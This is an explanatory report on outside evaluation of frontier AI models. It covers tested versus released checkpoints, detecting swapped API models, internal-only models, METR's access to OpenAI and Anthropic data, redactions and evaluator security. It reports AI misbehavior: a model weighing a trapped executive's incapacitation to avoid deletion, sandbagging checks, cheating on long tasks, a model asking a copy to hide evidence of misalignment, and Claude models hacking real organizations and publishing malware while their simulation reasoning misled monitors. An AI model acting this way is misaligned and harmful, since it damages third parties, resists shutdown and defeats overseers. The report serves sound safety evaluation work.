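The tested model is often not exactly the one that gets used. A developer may keep training a model after outsiders have tested it, release it with different safeguards, or later change what runs behind the API. It may also keep its strongest model for its own staff, in which case no pre-release test takes place. Each of these has happened at least once, but outsiders can rarely tell how much difference it made.

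### GPT-4's first outside testers

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple scaffold that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up an open-source language model on a new server. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

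ARC had access to several early versions of the model but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune any of them. The final version could take in more text at once and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI itself wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgement" of the released model was possible.

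### Which checkpoint did testers get?

System cards now often state which version an outsider tested. Most of the examples below come from miclchen's collection.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | ARC | Several early versions, not the final one |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | External red-teamers | Snapshots from different stages of training and safety work |
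| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | An early snapshot, received 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints, received 12 and 10 days before release |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | The final checkpoint |

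None of these descriptions gives the amount or purpose of any training that followed. A week before release, the long first stage of training is almost certainly over, and the remaining work is probably fine-tuning and corrections. An "early snapshot" could therefore be nearly identical to the released model or lack an important improvement. Testing two checkpoints helps, because a rise in scores from the earlier to the later one would be a warning that the released model might be stronger still.

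### Do late changes matter?

A developer can reply that small changes between checkpoints seldom alter dangerous capabilities. A model acquires most of its knowledge over months of training, and a few days of adjusting its tone or refusals are unlikely to add knowledge of virology. Anthropic (2025) used this kind of reasoning when it extended a risk assessment of Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1, which it considered similar enough.

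Some indirect evidence supports this reply. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five open models with compressed copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. On a broad test of knowledge, no model's score moved by more than half a percentage point. But on a mathematics test, one small model, Llama 3 8B, fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, a loss of about a quarter. Compression is also an imperfect comparison for further training, because it is meant to preserve a model's abilities, while further training is usually meant to improve them.

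Other evidence suggests that the difference between checkpoints can matter. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. Luck or a larger budget may partly explain why no earlier checkpoint had done so, since even this one failed most of its attempts. The password-locked models often recovered most of a hidden ability after fine-tuning on a single example, which shows that very little training can have a large effect when the ability is already there.

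The reply is therefore most convincing for a model that fails nearly every dangerous task, because a few extra percentage points would not matter. It is much weaker for a model just below a developer's threshold. It also applies to capabilities more than to propensities, because developers often use late training to change how a model behaves. OpenAI found, for example, that the released GPT-4 behaved much more safely in most cases than the early version.

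A direct test would be to run the same dangerous-capability tasks on successive checkpoints of one model. Developers are well placed to do this. OpenAI built automated tests for GPT-4 partly to compare checkpoints during training, though these tests measured prohibited content such as hate speech and advice on self-harm. An outside evaluator could also repeat a small part of its own test on the final version, if the developer gave it another day or two.

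### Different safeguards

Testers and users may encounter different safeguards even when the underlying model is the same. Testing without safeguards, such as on a helpful-only version, can reveal what the model is capable of but not whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore argues that companies should report results from both before and after they add safeguards.

Anthropic's 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of one model, shows how large the difference can be. Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards against high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Fable 5, whose filters pass such requests to Opus 4.8, scored about the same as the older model. An outsider who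 ran a hacking test on Fable 5 would thus mostly have measured Opus 4.8 and learned little about what an attacker could do after defeating the filters.

Safeguards can also differ between groups of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these chats took place over eleven months. An evaluator who tested the filtered public product would not have been testing the system the contractors used.

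### Could an outsider notice a swap?

After a release, a company can change the model behind an API while keeping its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term "temporal validity" for the period during which an audit result still accurately describes the model behind that name. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. To apply this rule, an auditor has to notice that the model has changed.

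Some changes have been easy to notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 when the version of the chatbot Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Subtler changes to a model are hard to detect from its text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its compressed copy, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. A statistical comparison of outputs sometimes detected when a provider had completely replaced a larger model with its compressed copy. But when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the copy, the test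 flagged it about as often as it would have flagged an honest provider. A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Researchers have since tried to catch partial swaps. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, and detects low rates of substitution with few queries. Tests can also wrongly flag an honest provider, which may change its settings for good reasons. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing methods either make this mistake or miss models derived from the advertised one.

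Many of these methods also require a trusted copy of the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares the API's answers with those of a trusted copy on the tester's own computer. This works for open models, but outside testers don't have such a copy of a closed model.

The tester can instead compare the API with itself at two different times. Chauvin and colleagues send it the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers repeat the request and take averages. If *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i* in the earlier period, *b*ᵢ the average in the later one, and *k* the number of tokens, the difference between the periods is

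*S* = (1/*k*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

They then shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times and recalculate *S*. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the two real periods do, something has probably changed. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Checking an API every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

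Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which many companies host. The exceptions included one change to xAI's Grok 4 and one to OpenAI's GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure, but they found none on the 19 endpoints OpenAI ran itself. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the two that declined, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

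An evaluator could record these probabilities on the last day of a test and compare them with the released model's. This would show whether anything had changed but not what, because a harmless change of server software can alter the probabilities just as new training can. The method also requires an API that returns probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a popular gateway did so, and Cai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding prompts for which a tiny change in the model noticeably alters the output. It claims accuracy comparable to methods that use probabilities.

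Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the most reliable solution. These are sealed areas of a processor that can prove which software and model weights they are running. A tester could check, without seeing the weights, that the released model had the same digital fingerprint as the tested one. In their trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced tokens processed per second by less than 3%. But the developer would have to install the hardware and agree to the checks.

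### When harm comes before release

A model can be dangerous before release, and ensuring that the tested model matches the released one does not address that danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes three ways this can happen. Someone may steal the model's weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company, perhaps even during training. A test just before release does little about theft and comes too late for misuse or sabotage that has already happened inside the company.

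METR adds that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from its API or stop using it internally, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them. METR therefore recommends that developers forecast what their next models will be able to do and, at a minimum, test each one before its staff use it widely. A month later, METR (2025) wrote that its own tests of GPT-4.5 could not rule out all large-scale risks, partly because pre-release tests don't address internal use.

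In a July 2026 post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart misaligned model would already do damage in training or in the developer's own tests. During safety tests that same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Hobbhahn's statement applies better to misaligned models than to misuse by the public. Someone outside the company who wants help with a biological weapon usually can't use a model until it is released, so testing before release can still prevent that harm. METR calls pre-release testing probably necessary but not sufficient.

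A developer can use a model extensively without releasing it, as Anthropic did with "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, and that it had no plans to release Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) relays Anthropic's description of Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

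Model 2 is not known to have caused any harm, and Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. But checks that begin with a planned release would never have covered this model. Delaying a release has a similar limitation. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The delay kept Astra from the public for longer, but would not in itself have restricted its use inside the company.

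Outsiders have begun to examine internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* presents it as part of an effort to measure how dangerous models are while they are still secret. METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic issues these every three to six months rather than with each release, so they can cover a model like Model 2. Staff may have used the model for months by then, however.

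Testing earlier is also risky, because the harm may happen during the test. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, an incident in Anthropic's own evaluations in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

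## What do evaluators gain when developers share more?

When developers share more, evaluators can answer questions that no test of a model can settle, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's own research, but they don't always measure the model itself any better. The best evidence comes from METR's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, because the same group worked with different levels of access, ranging from two weeks of API use to large amounts of internal data. In the same period, Anthropic had full access to its own records and still overlooked serious incidents in them.

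### Reading the reasoning of GPT-5 and its successor

METR based its 2025 assessment of GPT-5, which it called "a big step forward", on the model's written reasoning and statements from OpenAI as well as test scores. The reasoning included non-standard language, which makes it harder to tell what a model intends. In November, METR found similar passages from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In one, the model wrote that some solutions to a programming problem might be invalid because of "code illusions".

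Access to a model's reasoning can also show evaluators what it considered before behaving well. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die, and ran each ten times. In the last scenario, an executive who is about to delete the model is trapped, and the model can cancel the emergency services. The model never took the harmful action in any of the three scenarios. But in one run of the last, it noted that the deletion might stop if the executive were incapacitated, before deciding not to cancel the services. GPT-5 also never took the harmful action, but METR had tested it in these scenarios without seeing its reasoning and so could not tell whether it had considered the same thing.

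METR also looked for signs that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was sandbagging. A monitor based on GPT-5 searched the reasoning from 51 runs and flagged seven, all of which human reviewers judged to be false alarms. In an earlier check, such a monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could miss about one in five. METR had not yet analyzed the reasoning from all its main test runs, and described its evidence against sandbagging as weak. OpenAI also did not guarantee that it would delete data from the version with visible reasoning, a drawback for an evaluator with secret test questions.

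### What METR took on trust

A developer assurance is a statement by the developer that an evaluator relies on but cannot check. The day after METR first received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model and the company. METR published a summary of the answers and wrote that it had not verified them but would "assume they are true".

| OpenAI's assurance | What METR used it to support | What METR could check itself |
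|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The test results were not misleading | A sample of 81 transcripts with visible reasoning |
| The model's abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and its reasoning was as easy to monitor as METR would expect | The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its own measurements of the trend |
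| OpenAI knew of no evidence against METR's core results and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | METR had not greatly underestimated the model | A few alternative scaffolds |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and people had some oversight of its security-critical work | The model had no easy way to sabotage safety or tamper with evidence | Very little from outside |
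| Confidential information about METR's forecasting assumptions | Models of the next six months would stay below a time horizon of 20 hours | Its own data on past models |

METR estimated the model's time horizon from its own tests, but its conclusion that the model and its successors over the next six months posed little risk also depended on OpenAI's assurances. If OpenAI had unknowingly suppressed an ability in training, METR's measurement and its worst-case forecast of about 13 hours would both have been too low, and the true figure might have exceeded 20 hours.

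METR had other reasons for its conclusion. It thought a model would need to be reliable to carry out sophisticated sabotage, and this one succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half an hour. It also cited research suggesting that current AI agents are bad at hiding complicated reasoning from monitors. A false assurance about sandbagging would therefore have weakened METR's case but not destroyed it. The assurance about safety work is harder to replace, because it concerns how OpenAI used the model inside the company.

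OpenAI might have had similar models in-house well before the release, so METR moved the starting point of its forecast back by 60 days. It chose that number before OpenAI told it anything. The information it received later helped it test this guess and made it more confident that 20 hours was a safe upper bound. Readers can't judge how much more confident they should be, because the information is still secret.

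OpenAI also warned METR on November 12 that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint, and said that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR needed this warning because a bug can look just like a weakness of the model when the model is tested through an API. METR collected the main results in its report after the warning, and sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on November 14.

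### Good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but no clear measurement

METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including the raw reasoning and a version without guardrails. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up the company's own scaffold. METR still could not produce a reliable time horizon.

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model tasks for which it knows or has estimated how long a skilled person would need, then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's time horizon, the chance that the model succeeds is

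*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A time horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model can run for 11 hours, a confusion that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* warns against.

The estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, because that is where a strong model starts to fail. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of them, so the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. In the second case, the model's success rate fell so little over the available tasks that the curve put *h* far outside the range they can measure. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The same decision had mattered much less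 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found cheating in 14 of 385 runs, and counting those runs as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

Deeper access to the model would not have solved this problem. METR needed long tasks on which cheating is difficult, and it has to build those itself. It had a related problem that month with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR therefore could not set an upper bound and said it would need more hard tasks.

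In both cases, METR fell back on trends and information from the developer. For Mythos 5, Anthropic shared a little evidence suggesting that the model's progress was roughly on trend. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model would neither fully automate AI research nor reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR could say something useful about risk without a reliable measurement of its own, but an error in OpenAI's scores could have affected its judgment.

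OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, since a company that could detect such behavior would probably also detect worse behavior, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But if a later model produced fewer incidents, METR would not know whether it behaved better or had learned to hide more. METR wrote that finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, so a traditional pre-release test can't settle the question.

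Later work inside OpenAI made this less reassuring. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. In October 2026, METR announced that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. The incidents OpenAI reported show that its monitoring caught some misbehavior, but they don't show how much it missed.

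### Checking Anthropic's own case

METR has also reviewed documents in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. The first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. Four more followed in 2026.

In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work in a way that could lead to catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, which it said included five passages of non-public text. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment. The model might have recognized the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehavior the tests had missed, so it suspected that more remained undetected. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already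 been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Much of its criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

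The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), again dealt with misalignment. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and the reviewers described it as relatively lightweight. They tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

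In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found weaknesses in the argument for it. Seeing more of the evidence let METR find such weaknesses, which Anthropic could then correct, but it did not let METR confirm that the models were safe. METR's agreement rested largely on how the models had performed elsewhere and on what they could not yet do. This reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, and evaluators don't have it at all for a very capable model that nobody has used yet.

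### What internal records added

In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI helps a company build better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than expected. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A test of a single model gives only indirect evidence of such acceleration. An evaluator also needs to know how fast the company's models were improving before, how fast they are improving now, and how much of the difference is due to AI.

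METR's first attempts combined small tests with information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It also ran a few tests during 10 business days of API access. Three weeks later, for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had 10 business days of access and used five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR cautioned that it had not checked whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessed the model's alignment.

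Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing had produced findings consistent with this. METR had said that its work was not meant to verify any threshold, but a reader could easily take Anthropic's statement as independent confirmation.

Six weeks later, METR published a much deeper study with more worrying conclusions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of the speedup, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they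 had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

This does not directly contradict what Anthropic wrote in September. If the pace doubled and AI caused, say, 60% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, which is less than two. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

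The scores for unreleased models seem to have been important. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could still believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores for unreleased models ruled that out, and evaluators could not have obtained them by testing public models.

METR used the same internal data for its fourth review of the year, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low on July 15, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. It published the review on November 5, almost four months later, which was too late for a warning to affect how Anthropic used those models in the meantime.

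METR treats the deeper study as the better guide. METR (2026) wrote its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using API access and some information from Anthropic. When it published them in November, it referred readers to the deeper study for METR's broader understanding. The change in METR's views doesn't isolate the value of access, since METR also had more time and newer models to study. But the deeper study drew on evidence that only Anthropic had.

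### Who decides what the public learns

As Anthropic shared more with METR, it also removed more from what METR could publish.

| METR's work | The developer's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |
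| October review on misalignment | Anthropic could block the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| November study of research speed | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the redactions in the November study were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted parts, so it published a list of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

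This is better than a silent omission, because readers know that something is missing. But they have to trust METR much as METR had to trust OpenAI's assurances a year earlier. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Other experts who might interpret the evidence differently can't see it.

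Wider access does not always lead to so many redactions. METR's study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 also used companies' internal information. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the text. The November study dealt with how Anthropic trains its models, which is what competitors would most like to know.

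METR told readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of its conclusions about risk. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for confidential details, and said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not use its review to approve conclusions about risk.

### Dangers that Anthropic missed in its own records

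After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 runs. In all three, Claude was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a hacker must break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations.

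In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, noticed any of them at the time. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had also not noticed.

This search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. In its later analysis, Anthropic explained that it had overlooked the set of transcripts that revealed the incident, and found them in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

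Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing to let METR look. Outside access can therefore help even when the outsider is no better at searching than the developer. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. It can see transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information.

In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR suspected that the model might have misbehaved in ways that nobody had detected. An early version had already attacked real systems in the January incident, and the transcripts were in Anthropic's files. METR could not have learned this by asking Anthropic, because Anthropic did not know. A developer's assurances can be wrong for the same reason. If an evaluator had asked Anthropic in May whether its hacking tests were cut off from the internet, the company could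 honestly have said yes and been wrong.

Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Nobody had thought to try a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The test would have been quick to run, since at that rate two runs would have had a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of revealing the problem.

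Anthropic also misread the transcripts at first. In July it judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but its behavior did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

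An outside evaluator who could only read the model's reasoning might easily have made the same mistake. Anthropic found that its new automated monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation misled them too. To test that argument, an evaluator must be able to change the record and run the model again. Anthropic has published the transcript of the incident so that others can study it.

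Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported a series of unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet, which the institute had found through its own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was testing it without its usual cyber safeguards. METR's report on the same model before its June release had focused on capabilities.

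Some failures have nothing to do with how a model behaves. For example, The Next Web reported that a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractor chats lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it that August. An evaluator could have tested the model for months without finding the gap, because finding it required a record of which conversations the filters covered.

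## What would fuller access cost, and can it be given safely?

Developers have good reasons to guard the records and model internals that evaluators learn most from. Giving access is riskiest when a copy of the model leaves the developer's computers, but evaluators can do most of what they want without taking a copy. By late 2026, outsiders had worked with internal systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and others had tested a small Google model inside sealed hardware that hid its weights. The staff time and delays involved are harder to judge because developers have published almost no figures on them.

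### What developers risk

Anyone who copies a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this leak as an example of accidental exposure. The leak is a reason to avoid sending out copies, but it is not an argument against letting evaluators use a model that stays on the developer's servers.

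Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, with Google's support. They consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators, and rated how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. A rating of "high" means the harm would be much harder to cause without that access. Some of their ratings are below.

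| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing the developer's test results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

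The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because someone could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. Even ordinary queries can help a rival. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models. But once a model is on sale, any customer can send queries, so giving a tester query access adds little to this risk.

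Some trade secrets leak in less obvious ways. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees token probabilities may be able to work out a model's internal dimensions. In the last step of its calculation, a model turns a list of *h* numbers into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens, always using the same table of weights *W*:

scores = *W* × (list of *h* numbers).

Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns of *W*. An evaluator who collects many more than *h* lists can calculate how many are independent of one another, which will be *h* or very close to it. A competitor could learn something about the model's size this way, but could not run a copy of it. Activations and gradients reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues warn that access to them might let an evaluator recover some of the weights.

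Evaluators also produce dangerous information. A tester who defeats a safety filter has a method that criminals could use, and transcripts of biology tests may discuss particular pathogens. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also mention the harm to a developer's reputation if worrying behavior became public. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because the public may need to know about that behavior.

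Another risk arises when an evaluator works with several rival developers. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and for one project in early 2026 it had access to the most capable internal models at four of them. Its staff could remember which methods worked at one company and unintentionally tell another. Developers use contracts to limit this risk. One contract, which OpenAI has published excerpts from, protects most information for two years and trade secrets for as long as they remain secret.

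### Two attacks on METR

An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that spring.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, but the server held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had built the application with AI, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got the key by asking an agent for it, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and often produce meaningless error messages. The developer had also granted the credits for free, so METR didn't get a bill that would have shown the problem.

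In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws, and tried to trick its staff into revealing credentials. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through its public transcript viewer. The database should have contained nothing sensitive, but METR had mistakenly included some outputs from restricted models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. While it investigated the attack, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data.

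METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information, but considers both attacks near-misses. Weeks before the first attack, METR had published an account of how it protects confidential information. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its outputs. They refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda", even among colleagues who know which model it is. METR tells staff not to make sweeping comparisons of companies based on non-public information, and warns them about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

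In March, limiting sensitive access to a few people reduced the damage, because the thief got only a key to public models. In May, the barriers did not protect the misfiled outputs, which stayed private because the attackers missed the flaw. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems, which a small evaluator might struggle to afford. Strictly separating work on different companies' models can also make testing less informative, since a researcher who finds an alarming pattern in one company's model may not be free to look for it in another's.

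### Access that leaves the weights in place

An API can offer more than prompts and answers. An evaluator could use it to fine-tune the model on examples or to get the activations from a certain layer. The developer's servers do the calculation and send back only the result. The developer can log every request, limit how much data the API returns and make the account expire. Companies have offered parts of this for frontier models, including fine-tuning on custom data, control over how the model picks words, and token probabilities. Full access to activations and gradients was still a proposal in January 2026.

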